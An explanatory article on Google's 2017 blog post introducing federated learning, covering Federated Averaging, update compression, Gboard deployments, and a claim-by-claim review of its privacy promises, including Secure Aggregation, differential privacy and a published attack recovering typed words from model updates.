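# Google's 2017 Blog Post Introducing Federated Learning

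## What the post announced

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model across many devices, which keep their own data and send only changes to the model to a central server. Brendan McMahan and Daniel Ramage introduced the method to the public on 6 April 2017 in *Federated Learning: Collaborative Machine Learning without Centralized Training Data*, a post on Google's research blog. They reported that Google was testing it in Gboard, the company's keyboard for Android phones. The post is about a thousand words long and contains no equations.

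### Authors and dates

McMahan and Ramage were both research scientists at Google. Ramage had worked there since 2011, according to his Google Research staff page, *Daniel Ramage*, which also lists a 2015 workshop paper on the same problem, then called "federated optimization". They wrote on behalf of a large group, thanking 25 colleagues by name as well as partners in the Gboard team. Google Research's profile *Blaise Aguera y Arcas* now credits one of the 25, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, with inventing federated learning.

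McMahan, Moore and colleagues had already posted the first version of a paper on the method, *Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging* (2016), on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in February 2016. A revised version, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017), appeared at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, on 20–22 April 2017, two weeks after the post. VentureBeat's *Following Apple, Google tests differential privacy in Gboard for Android* (2017), a news report from the day of the post, dated the publication of the research to "the past few days", but the first version of the paper was already about fourteen months old.

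The April 2017 post was therefore new in reporting the method's use on real phones. McMahan and colleagues had run their 2016 experiments in a controlled environment with a fixed set of simulated devices, and did not address practical problems such as phones that never reply or that return corrupted results.

### Models, training and the data centre

A machine-learning model is a calculation with adjustable numbers in it. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* these numbers go by the name of parameters. A lesson in the company's introductory course, Google's *Linear regression*, has a model with only two of them, which predicts how many miles a car travels on a gallon of fuel from how heavy the car is:

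predicted miles per gallon = *b* + *w* × (weight of the car in thousands of pounds)

With *w* at −5.44 and *b* at 35.94, the prediction for a 3,000-pound car is about 19.6 miles per gallon. A neural network, the kind of model behind most speech and image recognition, also uses its parameters to turn inputs into predictions, but it has far more of them.

Training is the search for good parameter values. It needs examples with known answers, called labels. Here the examples are cars, and the labels are their measured fuel consumption. The loss is the gap between the model's predictions and the labels. Gradient descent, the standard method, reduces the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the loss with the current parameters, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce it, and moves each one a little that way. Each step replaces a parameter *w* with *w* −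 *ηg*, where *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In Google's example, the loss stops falling after about 1,000 steps.

Going through every example in a large dataset before each step would be slow, so engineers generally use stochastic gradient descent, which looks at a small batch at a time. Each step then takes little computation, but training requires a great many steps. McMahan and colleagues mention one model for recognising handwritten digits that took 50,000 steps on batches of 60 images. Each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so any delay in reaching the data recurs thousands of times.

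The main technical reason companies gathered training data in data centres is that fast connections there keep the delay small, and engineers can spread the examples evenly over the servers so that each holds a fair sample of the whole. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that this approach assumes that whoever builds the model controls the full dataset and keeps it in one place. For a keyboard, the full dataset is everything people type, which the paper says includes passwords.

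Running a finished model, known as inference, takes much less computation than training one. It requires only the parameters and one new input, with no training examples. By early 2017 Google already had models that ran entirely on small devices. *On-Device Machine Intelligence* (Ravi, 2017), published two months before the post, described a version of Smart Reply, a feature that suggests answers to incoming messages, that worked on a watch without contacting Google's servers. Google could use the full power of the cloud to train that model, and the watch only had to run it. The model could also adapt to its owner's writing style, but Ravi did not describe any way for one watch's adaptation to improve the model on other people's watches.

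McMahan and Ramage compared federated learning with on-device Smart Reply and the Mobile Vision API, a Google toolkit for analysing images on phones. Those two tools made predictions on the phone. Federated learning would also train the model there and combine the results from many phones.

### The training cycle and its stated benefits

The post opened by describing the standard practice of centralising data, without criticising it. In the second sentence McMahan and Ramage praised Google's data centres as "one of the most secure and robust cloud infrastructures". They then presented federated learning as "an additional approach" for models that learn from the way people use their phones. Near the end they wrote that Google would keep advancing cloud machine learning. So the subtitle's "without Centralized Training Data" applies to the models Google chose to train this way, and the company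 did not promise to centralise less data elsewhere.

They explained the method itself as a cycle:

1. The phone downloads the current version of the shared model.
2. It trains that model further on the data it holds.
3. It condenses the resulting changes into a small update.
4. It sends the update, and nothing else, to Google over an encrypted connection.
5. The server immediately averages the update with those from other phones and applies the result to the shared model.

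The cycle then repeats with the improved model, and each pass is called a round. The training data stays on the phone throughout, and McMahan and Ramage say that Google stores no individual update in the cloud. In the 2016 paper, McMahan and colleagues reasoned that an update exists to improve one particular version of the model, so there is no reason to keep it once the server has applied it. They presented this as an application of data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a task needs and discarding it as soon as possible. They called the method federated learning because a "loose federation" of devices does the learning, coordinated by a central server.

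McMahan and Ramage claimed that federated learning allows smarter models, lower latency (a shorter wait for a prediction), less power consumption, and privacy. They gave no measurements for these benefits, and some are better supported than others.

Smarter models are plausible because phones provide better training data. McMahan and colleagues had argued that people write differently in chat messages than in Wikipedia articles, and that their phone photos probably look little like those on the photo-sharing site Flickr. A model trained on what people do on their phones should therefore outperform one trained on public substitutes.

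Lower latency is harder to credit to federated learning. A phone that runs its own model avoids the delay of contacting a server, but the watches Ravi described already had that advantage, with a model that Google could train in the cloud. Power savings are hard to credit to it for a similar reason. Local predictions may save the energy of sending requests over the network, but local training is extra work for the phone, and the post contains no figures to show which effect is larger. The post also describes federated learning as "ensuring" privacy, which is a strong word for a system whose cryptographic protection, according to a later passage, was still being developed.

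McMahan and Ramage described one more benefit, which they called immediate. Because the phone has just trained a copy of the model on its owner's habits, it can use that copy at once to give personalized predictions, without waiting for the averaged version. They presented this as something federated learning makes possible, but did not say that Gboard was doing it.

### What was running, what was being built, what was hoped for

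The rest of the post needs the same care because it describes work at different stages. In April 2017 Google was testing federated learning in Gboard and preparing a cryptographic protocol, Secure Aggregation, for use in products. It also hoped to apply federated learning to typing and photographs.

Google was testing federated learning on Gboard's query suggestions, which are searches the keyboard offers while the user types. When a suggestion appeared, the phone recorded information about the context and whether the user clicked. The record stayed on the phone, where federated learning used it to improve the next version of the suggestion model. The task was suitable because the click served as a label that users supplied without being asked. McMahan and Ramage wrote of deploying the technology to "millions" of different phones, but they did not say how many were taking part, how long the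 test had run, or whether the suggestions had improved. Andrew, Eichner and colleagues (2018) gave a fuller account a year later in *Applied Federated Learning*, which describes a model for Gboard's suggestions that they trained and deployed in this way.

Google had to do without nearly all the conveniences of training in a data centre. The data is spread across millions of phones, with a lot on some and almost none on others. The connections are slow, and a phone is available only now and then. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues expected that phones would upload at one megabyte per second at best and that each would join only a small number of training rounds a day.

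McMahan and Ramage listed several remedies. The main algorithm, Federated Averaging, has each phone do more computation before it reports back, and needs 10 to 100 times less communication than applying stochastic gradient descent directly across phones. A compression technique shrinks uploads by up to another 100 times, partly through quantization, which stores each number less precisely to save space. They had also designed separate algorithms for a simpler class of models, useful for predicting whether somebody will click on something. In these models most of the inputs are zero, and the loss has no local minima above its lowest level. All of these methods existed as research, but the post does not make clear which of them the Gboard test used.

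The software on the phone was a miniature version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. It trained only while the phone was idle, plugged in and on a free wireless connection, so that, in the words of the post, there was "no impact on the phone's performance". This schedule has a drawback that the 2016 paper had raised but McMahan and Ramage left out. The phones available at a given moment are not a fair sample of all users, because people in different places charge their phones at different times. In the paper's example, speakers of American English will probably plug in at different hours from speakers of British English.

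The post then describes Secure Aggregation, a protocol that would let the server decrypt only the average of the updates, and only if hundreds or thousands of users had taken part. Nobody could inspect a single phone's update before averaging. McMahan and Ramage had a design, which they called the first of its kind practical for large neural networks and unreliable real-world connections. A production version was still in progress, and they expected to deploy it "in the near future", so the phones in the Gboard test did not yet have this protection. Their updates were encrypted on the way to Google, but users then had to rely on Google to follow its own procedure of averaging the updates immediately and storing none of them.

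### Admitted limits and the appeal to researchers

McMahan and Ramage conceded that federated learning could not solve every problem in machine learning, and gave two examples where it does not fit. One is learning to tell dog breeds apart, which requires photographs that somebody has carefully labelled with the right breed. Ordinary phone use does not produce such labels. Sharing a picture of a dog shows that the picture is worth sharing, but does not identify the breed.

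The other example is the spam filter in Gmail, Google's email service. The messages needed to train it are already in the cloud, so training on phones would not keep them from Google. This second limit considerably narrows what the announcement could change, because it excludes data already stored on Google's servers. That leaves information Google would otherwise have to start collecting or do without.

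Google also hoped to use federated learning to improve the keyboard's language models, by training on what people actually type, and photo rankings, by training on which photos people look at, share or delete. McMahan and colleagues had used the same two tasks as examples in 2016 because people label the data through ordinary use. The next word a person types is the correct prediction, and deleting a photo indicates what the person thinks of it. Both tasks also involve far more intimate data than a record of clicks on suggested searches. Judging by the post, both uses were still only plans in April 2017.

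At the end of the post, McMahan and Ramage told other researchers that federated learning would require new tools and "a new way of thinking", in which people develop, train and evaluate a model without seeing or labelling the raw data, and communication is the limiting factor. They thought the benefits to users justified the trouble, and said Google was publishing its work in the hope of a wide conversation among specialists.

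This is hard for practitioners because when a model makes mistakes, engineers usually start by looking at the examples it got wrong, and with federated learning those examples are on other people's phones. Ramage and other researchers returned to this problem in a 2020 paper. They proposed training a second model, also by federated learning, to generate artificial examples that resemble the hidden data, so that engineers could inspect those instead.

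## How the phones train a shared model, and what happened in Gboard

### Federated Averaging, step by step

Federated Averaging combines the phones' work with a weighted average. McMahan and colleagues set out each round as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction *C* of the phones and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone divides its examples into batches of size *B* and takes one step of gradient descent for each batch.
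3. The phone goes through all its examples *E* times in this way, then sends back the result.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more examples.

The last step has a short formula:

new shared model = Σ (*nₖ* / *n*) × *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is phone *k*'s model after training, *nₖ* is the number of examples on that phone, and *n* is the total number of examples on all the phones in the round. In the post, phones send changes instead of whole models, which gives the same result. All the phones start from the same model, so adding their average change to it gives the average of their new models. The data centre only combines results, a division of labour that Murat Demirbas highlighted in the blog post *Paper summary* (2017).

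*C* controls how many phones work at once, and *E* and *B* control how much work each phone does before sending back its result. A phone with 600 examples, a batch size of 10 and 20 passes takes 1,200 steps in a single round. If the phone instead treats all its data as one batch and goes through it once, it takes one step per round. McMahan and colleagues used this version as their baseline.

A small example shows what the extra steps gain. Suppose the model is a single number *w*, which should be as close as possible to all the examples. The loss on an example *x* is ½(*w* − *x*)², so the gradient on each phone is *w* minus the average of that phone's examples. The model starts at 0. With a step size of 0.5, each step moves a phone's copy of *w* halfway to that phone's average.

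| | Phone A | Phone B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 30 examples averaging 2 | 10 examples averaging 6 | 3 (the best value) |
| After one local step | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| After two local steps | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

With one local step per round, the shared model reaches 1.5 after the first round. In the second round, both phones start at 1.5. Phone A moves to 1.75 and phone B to 3.75, and their weighted average is 2.25. With two local steps per round, the model reaches 2.25 after one round, with half the communication.

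The extra steps also make the phones' models diverge. Phone A's model moves toward 2 and phone B's toward 6, and the longer they train alone, the closer each gets to a model that suits only its owner. In this example that does no harm, because the weighted average of 2 and 6 happens to be the best shared value, 3. Suppose instead that phone B's loss is three times as steep, so that its gradient is 3(*w* − 6). The best shared value becomes 4, and one-step rounds would settle there. But phones that trained to the end would still return 2 and 6, and the server would get 3 in every round.

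Averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. Their average performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated Averaging gives all the phones the same starting model in each round, which helps explain why it works. In an experiment on Shakespeare's plays, however, training stalled or diverged when clients made very many passes over their data between averages, and the researchers suggested reducing the local training in later stages.

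### How much communication it saves

McMahan and Ramage's claim of "10-100x less communication" comes from simulations in which McMahan and colleagues counted the rounds that Federated Averaging and the one-step baseline needed to reach a target accuracy. They tested both methods on IID (independent and identically distributed) data, where every simulated phone holds a fair sample of the whole. They also tested them on non-IID data, where no single phone's examples represent the whole, as is normal with real phones.

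| Task | Data on each simulated phone | Rounds, one-step baseline | Rounds, Federated Averaging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next character in Shakespeare | One role's lines (non-IID) | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
| Next character in Shakespeare | Shuffled lines (IID) | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Shuffled images (IID) | 626 | 18 | 35× |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Mostly two digits only (non-IID) | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
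| Next word in social media posts | One author's posts (non-IID) | 820 | 35 | 23× |

Four of the five results fall within the claimed range. The exception is the digit task with non-IID data, for which the researchers sorted the images by digit and gave each simulated phone two blocks of them. They called this split "pathological" and meant it as a stress test, but it still shows how much the saving depends on the data. Three of the eight settings tested on it were slower than the baseline, and the slowest took 1,000 rounds, compared with 483 for the baseline.

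The 95× result is surprising at first, because non-IID data should be harder to train on. McMahan and colleagues guessed that a few roles have very many lines, which makes long local training on them especially useful. The next-word result is probably the best guide to how the method would perform on a keyboard. That experiment used 10 million public posts by more than 500,000 authors, with 200 authors in each round, and the target was 10.5% accuracy in predicting the next word.

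These are also the best settings from a large search. The researchers trained over 2,000 models for the smaller tasks and tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration. Engineers have less freedom to search on real phones, since every trial requires its own training rounds. Adding phones helped less than adding local work. In one digit experiment with non-IID data, going from 1 phone per round to 10 cut the number of rounds from 3,275 to 664, but going to 100 only cut it to 380.

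The paper also tested Federated Averaging on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, again with IID data. Federated Averaging needed 49 to 64 times fewer rounds than ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the pooled data, but that comparison counted every small batch as a round of communication. The saving was smaller against the one-step federated baseline, at about 13× for 80% accuracy and 10× for 82%. Federated Averaging reached 85% in 2,000 rounds, and the baseline never did.

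### Compressing the updates

Even with fewer rounds, each phone still has a large file to upload, and home connections usually upload more slowly than they download. The post's figure of "up to another 100x" for compression with random rotations and quantization comes from *Federated Learning: Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016).

The most extreme form of quantization replaces each number in an update with either the update's smallest or largest value, chosen at random with odds that make the result right on average. If the values run from −1 to 1, a phone would send 0.5 as 1 three times out of four and as −1 otherwise. This makes each phone's update very noisy, but much of the noise cancels when the server averages many updates. The method works poorly when most values are near 0 and a few are large, because all the small values turn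 into extremes. The phone therefore first applies a random rotation to the update, which spreads its size more evenly over the numbers, and the server later reverses the rotation.

Sending one bit in place of a standard 32-bit number shrinks an update by a factor of 32 at most, so rotation and quantization alone cannot reach 100×. Larger reductions also needed subsampling, a technique the post left out, in which each phone sends only a random selection of the numbers. On CIFAR-10, Konečný and colleagues kept 6.25% of the numbers, a 16× reduction, and used two bits for each, a further 16×. Together these made the updates to individual layers 256 times smaller, with only a minor slowdown in training. The researchers left the small first and last layers uncompressed. All the experiments already used Federated Averaging, so these reductions came on top of that algorithm's, and the word "another"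 in the post is fair.

The researchers also trained a next-word model on posts from 763,430 users of the discussion site Reddit. With rotation, cutting each number to two bits did not reduce accuracy. Training ran for 2,000 rounds with 50 users each, so most people's posts were never used.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, which used such compression. Although the post calls the update "small" and "focused", Bonawitz and colleagues note that for some language models it can be larger than the text the phone learned from. The size of an update depends on the number of parameters in the model, and even a phone with only a few messages has to send an update covering all of them. In such cases, uploading the raw data would use less bandwidth, and the reason to send an update instead is privacy.

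### The query-suggestion test

Andrew and colleagues later explained that Gboard used two models to suggest searches, and that federated learning trained only the second. The first, which Google trained on its servers, matched what the user typed against a list of known people, places and things. Typing "Let's eat at Charlie's", for example, might produce a suggestion to search for restaurants of that name. The second model estimated how likely the user was to click the suggestion, and Gboard hid it if the estimate was too low. Federated learning therefore had a smaller role than the post implied by describing improvements to the "query suggestion model".

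The filter began as a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability. The evidence included the user's past clicks, the first model's score for the suggestion, and the time and day. The labels came from clicks, as the post describes. Because the model was simple, the engineers could check it by reading its weights, without access to anyone's data. They noticed that one input had a weight of zero over most of its range, realised they had set the range too wide, and corrected this in later versions.

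A phone had to meet the post's conditions (idle, charging and on free Wi-Fi), have at least two gigabytes of memory, and be set to US or Canadian English. The target was 100 phones in each round, but the server could start with 80, and it gave them two minutes to report. This version used neither Secure Aggregation nor differential privacy.

Compared with using no filter, the first version of the filter raised the click-through rate, the share of suggestions that people click, by 14.5% in live use, and the third version raised it by 51.5%. The total number of clicks fell in both cases, to 77% of the unfiltered total with the first version and 82% with the third.

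The click-through rate can rise while clicks fall because the filter removes a larger share of suggestions than of clicks. Suppose Gboard would have shown 1,000 suggestions and received 100 clicks, a rate of 10%. The first filter let through 67.3% of suggestions, which drew 77.1% of the clicks. That leaves 673 suggestions and 77 clicks, a rate of about 11.5%. Users would have clicked 23 of the 327 hidden suggestions. A stricter threshold raised the rate by 34%, but it hid three quarters of the suggestions and kept only 32% of the clicks.

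The third version is better evidence of progress, since it beat the first on both measures. It included a small neural network that read the typed text, which the phones trained together with the rest of the filter. Andrew and colleagues did not compare any version with a filter trained on a server, and the developers had never had the data to train one. The results show that phones could train a useful model, but not whether it was as good as one trained centrally.

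The filter also performed worse in live use than in training, where the first version had appeared to keep 89% of the clicks and raise the rate by 17.4%. Andrew and colleagues suspected that the phones training the model differed from those using it. Most people charge their phones overnight, so training advanced quickly around midnight in North America and almost stopped around noon. Some of the few phones available in the daytime were probably older models whose batteries needed charging more often. Many others were in and around India, where it was already evening and phones often come set to US English. The model's errors rose during the American day and fell again at night. Google later fixed the problem with the language setting, but charging habits were harder to change.

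Bonawitz and colleagues found the same daily pattern across the production system, with four times as many phones taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest in a mainly American population. They acknowledged that training would leave out people who rarely have unmetered internet, but had not seen this harm a model in practice. As a safeguard, they tested each finished model on live users before release. Through monitoring, they had also found phones training when they should not have been. The post's promise of "no impact on the phone's performance" was therefore a design goal that engineers had to keep enforcing.

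### Keyboard language models and photo rankings

McMahan and Ramage hoped to extend the method to the keyboard's language models, and Google did so within about a year and a half. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, November 2018) describes a neural network that suggests the next word in Gboard. The network had 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. About 1.5 million phones trained it over 3,000 rounds, which took four to five days. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, this was roughly seven times slower than training the same model in a data centre.

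This time Hard and colleagues made a direct comparison by training an identical network on a server, using 7.5 billion sentences from people who had agreed to share snippets of their typing in Google apps. The phones used 600 million sentences, but these came from all kinds of apps and were not cut short.

| Measure | Older word-sequence model | Server-trained network | Phone-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
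| First suggestion correct, text on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| First suggestion correct, text on servers | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| First suggestion correct, live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |
| Suggestions clicked, live use | 2.13% | 2.36% | 2.35% |

These results give some support to the post's claim of "smarter models". The phone-trained network did better on the text people actually type, after training on far fewer sentences. But its lead in live use was tiny, and people clicked on its suggestions no more often. Most of the improvement over the old keyboard came from switching to a neural network. The two training runs also used different versions of gradient descent, so the comparison is not exact.

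Other keyboard features followed. *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (Ramaswamy, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) again reported better performance than a server-trained model. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) dealt with words missing from Gboard's dictionary. The keyboard cannot suggest these words and may "correct" them even when the user has typed them properly. *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (Hartmann, 2021) described how Google used the method outside the keyboard, for an Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select.

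By 2023, Gboard was using more than twenty language models trained with federated learning, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). These models suggested next words, offered longer completions and re-ranked possible words as people typed. Each training round now aimed to include 6,500 phones, up from 100 for the query filter. In live tests in seven languages or regional variants, the re-ranking models raised typing speed by 0.3% to 0.8%. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) described another model trained on phones, which helps decide when to correct a word and had by then been released to English users.

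Google has since changed the method. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new system in which phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to Google's servers. Training takes place there inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor designed to stop even the operator from reading the data. Google has already trained Gboard models this way, so the post's statement that "All the training data remains on your device" no longer holds for those models.

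The reasons go back to problems the query filter had run into. When Google trained a Japanese model under the old system for 38 days, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Under the new system, a phone only has to upload its examples once. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and typing speed held steady in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group.

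Google still calls this federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, had already proposed a definition based on users' control over their data. The 2019 definition had required the raw data to stay where it was.

Google also hoped in the post to use federated learning for photo ranking, but there seems to be no published record of it doing so. The 2024 and 2026 papers both list the company's uses of the method, and neither list includes photo ranking. The closest case in the 2024 paper is Apple Photos, which identifies iconic scenes with federated analytics, a related technique that gathers combined statistics from many devices.

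## The privacy promise, claim by claim

Four claims in the post support McMahan and Ramage's phrase "all while ensuring privacy":

1. The training data stays on the phone.
2. Only a small update leaves the phone, over an encrypted connection.
3. The server averages updates immediately and stores no individual ones.
4. Secure Aggregation will soon stop the server from inspecting any one phone's update.

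With enough effort, outsiders could check what a phone did by examining its software, but they could not check what Google's servers did, as Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2026. The claim about averaging and storage was therefore a promise by Google. Secure Aggregation was supposed to add a technical guarantee.

The post omits two qualifications that McMahan and colleagues made in the research paper. They wrote that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required", and that the strength of the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain.

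### The training data stays on the phone

This claim was accurate for the Gboard test. Andrew and colleagues also limited how long each phone kept its record of suggestions and clicks.

However, the claim covers only the data used for federated learning. Google also invites Gboard users to donate recordings of their speech, which it keeps for up to 18 months, according to its help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*. Users have to agree before Google collects recordings, whereas federated learning is on unless they turn it off.

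Keeping data on the phone is a form of data minimisation, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from anonymisation. Minimisation limits what anyone can see during training, while anonymisation limits what the result reveals about any one person. A company could do either without the other. It could collect everyone's messages but publish only a harmless summary, or collect very little and still release a model that repeats somebody's address. All four claims in the post are about minimisation.

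### Only a small encrypted update leaves the phone

The encrypted connection protects an update from eavesdroppers on the way, such as whoever runs the Wi-Fi network, but Google can read the update because its server decrypts it on arrival.

The word "only" is also slightly too strong. The phones that trained the query filter also sent performance measurements, including statistics about the data they had processed. Zhang and colleagues add that each phone sends a token to prove it is genuine, and that the server sees the phone's internet address. They say Google discards both before combining the updates.

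A more serious problem is that the update itself can reveal information about the user's data. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and usually contains much less. But in a footnote they described a simple model, with one input for each word, in which the update reveals exactly which words the user entered, because only those words produce non-zero values. They expected the sum of many updates to a large neural network to be harder to attack, but still not safe.

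In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) tried to recover text messages from updates to Gboard's own next-word model. They extracted the model from the app and trained copies of it on a collection of American text messages to produce updates like those a phone would send.

The typed words stand out because of the model's last layer. It has a separate parameter, called a bias, for each of the 9,502 words in the dictionary, and a higher bias makes the model more likely to suggest that word. Suppose the model gives a word probability *p* of coming next, and the learning rate is *η*. One training step then changes the word's bias in one of two ways:

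- If the user typed the word, its bias rises by *η* × (1 − *p*).
- If the user typed a different word, its bias falls by *η* × *p*.

*p* is usually tiny because the vocabulary has thousands of words. At a learning rate of 0.001, the bias of a typed word with a probability of 1% rises by 0.00099, while the bias of an untyped word with a probability of 0.01% falls by 0.0000001. An attacker can subtract the old biases from the new ones and list the words whose biases rose. Suliman and Leith tried this with the sentence "learning online is not so private". The biases of those six words each moved by between 0.00099 and 0.001, and no other word's bias moved in the same direction.

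This gives the words but not their order. To recover the order, Suliman and Leith used the updated model, which had just been trained on the user's text. They started a sentence with each recovered word and had the model continue it, using only words from the recovered list. They then compared the old and updated models to see which sentences had become much more predictable, since the user had probably typed those.

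The researchers ran the attack on sets of 16 to 256 sentences, each four words long. It recovered words accurately across different amounts of text and lengths of training. It recovered sentences better when the phone trained for longer, but it sometimes worked well after a single pass if the researchers exaggerated the update. Adding random noise on the phone gave little protection unless there was enough noise to ruin the model.

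The attack recovers names, slang and other words outside the dictionary only as "unknown", and it was tested on simulated updates. It also requires one person's update before it is averaged with others. Google's server had access to such updates, but Suliman and Leith did not claim that Google had used them to read anyone's messages. They found that someone who holds an update can recover something close to the original text.

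They also warned that Google might be able to tell whose text it was, because most of the diagnostic data Android phones send to the company carries an identifier that Google can link to the owner's account. Zhang and colleagues wrote a year later that the token used in federated learning contains no device identifier. Users have to trust Google about what the server does with the rest of the connection data.

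### Google averages updates at once and stores none

Zhang and colleagues describe the controls behind this promise. A team separate from Gboard runs the federated learning service, which does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them. Google enforces this with restricted permissions, code reviews and a rule that sensitive actions need approval from more than one person.

These are substantial precautions, and deleting updates quickly leaves little for a later intruder to steal. But the server still has to read each update to average it. Andrew and colleagues accepted that the server "needs to be trusted enough" to have that access. In their 2024 reassessment, Daly and colleagues wrote that in the systems of 2017 to 2020, a dishonest or compromised provider could have analysed updates before averaging them.

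McMahan and colleagues had suggested a further safeguard that the post did not mention. The server does not need to know who sent an update, so phones could send theirs through a trusted third party or an anonymising network such as Tor.

### Secure Aggregation "in the near future"

Secure Aggregation lets the server learn the sum of many updates without learning any individual update. Suppose phone A's update is 5 and phone B's is 9. The phones secretly agree on a random number, say 100, as a mask. Phone A adds it and sends 105, and phone B subtracts it and sends −91. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but when it adds them, the masks cancel and leave 14, the sum of the two updates.

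A real update needs a mask for every parameter. The phones also use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so the size of a masked number gives no hint of the original. If phone B lost its connection after phone A had sent 105, the mask would remain in the total, so the full protocol can finish without phones that drop out. With only two phones, anyone who knew phone A's update could subtract 5 from 14 to find phone B's. This is much harder with hundreds or thousands of phones.

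The phones set up their masks through Google's server, so a dishonest server could pose as phone B, agree on the mask with phone A, and subtract 100 from 105 to recover phone A's update. It could also fill a round with fake phones whose updates it already knew. The guarantee therefore holds only against an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives.

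Secure Aggregation would stop an intruder or employee who can read everything Google's server receives but cannot change its software. Daly and colleagues explained in 2024 that the honest-but-curious case covers this kind of attacker. Secure Aggregation would not stop a company determined to cheat, but Suliman and Leith went too far in concluding that it has no security benefit while Google runs both the server and the system that vouches for the phones' keys.

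Google took years to deliver Secure Aggregation. In 2022, Suliman and Leith reported that Gboard still lacked it. Android's text-selection feature had it before Gboard's language models did. In March 2023, Hartmann and Kairouz reported in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* that the feature now sent all its updates and performance measurements through the protocol. Google may have used Secure Aggregation elsewhere earlier, since they describe speeding up a version the company already had.

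Gboard's English correction model had the protection by June 2023. Gboard's first language model with the protection followed that month, more than six years after the post.

One obstacle was each phone's workload, which used to grow in proportion to the number of phones in the round. Hartmann and Kairouz described a newer version in which the workload grows much more slowly. Phones also had to stay online through several exchanges with the server. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) gave this as the reason the protocol had not spread more widely.

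### What the finished model can reveal

Even perfect Secure Aggregation can reveal private information, because the sum itself can contain it. Sun and Sun (2024), in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, encountered this problem while looking for new words to add to Gboard's dictionary. One of their methods used Secure Aggregation to combine everyone's unknown words into a single table. The server could not tell who had typed each word, but it could see every entry, possibly including usernames and credit card numbers.

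A trained model can also memorise unusual text from one person. Google sends the finished model to a great many phones, where other people can examine it, as Suliman and Leith did. Differential privacy addresses this risk by limiting how much any one person's data can change the result. The version used for Gboard's language models has three parts:

1. Each phone's update has a maximum size, and any larger update is scaled down to it.
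2. The server adds random noise to the combined update.
3. Each phone has to wait between contributions, which limits how often one person's data counts.

This limit covers everything a user contributes, so it still applies when somebody types the same secret many times.

Google reports the strength of the protection as a number called rho (*ρ*), and smaller values mean stronger privacy. In the simplest case, where the server releases one noisy total, the formula is:

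*ρ* = *Δ*² / (2*σ*²)

Here *Δ* is the most that one person can change the total, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size. If both are 10, *ρ* is 0.5. Doubling the noise to 20 cuts *ρ* to 0.125. The calculation for a full training run also depends on the number of rounds and how often each phone takes part.

In February 2022, Google released its first Gboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, a model that predicts the next word in Spanish. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) announced the method that month. The algorithm mattered because, as Xu and colleagues explain, it does not require the server to pick phones uniformly at random. Google could not do that because the set of available phones keeps changing.

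The table shows how the two protections arrived.

| Date | Model | Secure Aggregation | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gboard query filter | No | None |
| February 2022 | Gboard next word, Spanish | No | *ρ* = 0.81 |
| March 2023 | Android text selection | Yes | Very weak formal limit |
| Before June 2023 | Gboard next word, US English | No | *ρ* = 1.31 |
| June 2023 | Gboard next word, US English | Yes | *ρ* = 0.25 |

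For a single noisy total, going from 1.31 to 0.25 would mean raising the noise from about 0.6 to 1.4 times one person's maximum influence. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to better preliminary training on public text and changes to the rules on how often phones take part, and they report no loss in prediction quality. Secure Aggregation was not the reason for the improvement.

The strength of the guarantee varies widely between models. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had released more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy, and also gave the models' privacy limits as epsilon (*ε*), a more common measure. Adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e* to the power *ε*, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. The strongest guarantee had an *ε* of 0.994, which allows a factor of about 2.7, and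 the weakest had an *ε* of 13.69, which allows nearly 900,000. These are worst-case limits and real leakage may be far smaller, but a limit as loose as the weakest one guarantees little by itself.

For text selection, phones added a little noise to their own updates before Secure Aggregation, so even the sum the server received was noisy. The formal limit on leakage was weak, with an *ε* in the hundreds, but Hartmann and Kairouz found that the noise cut memorisation by more than half on a standard test.

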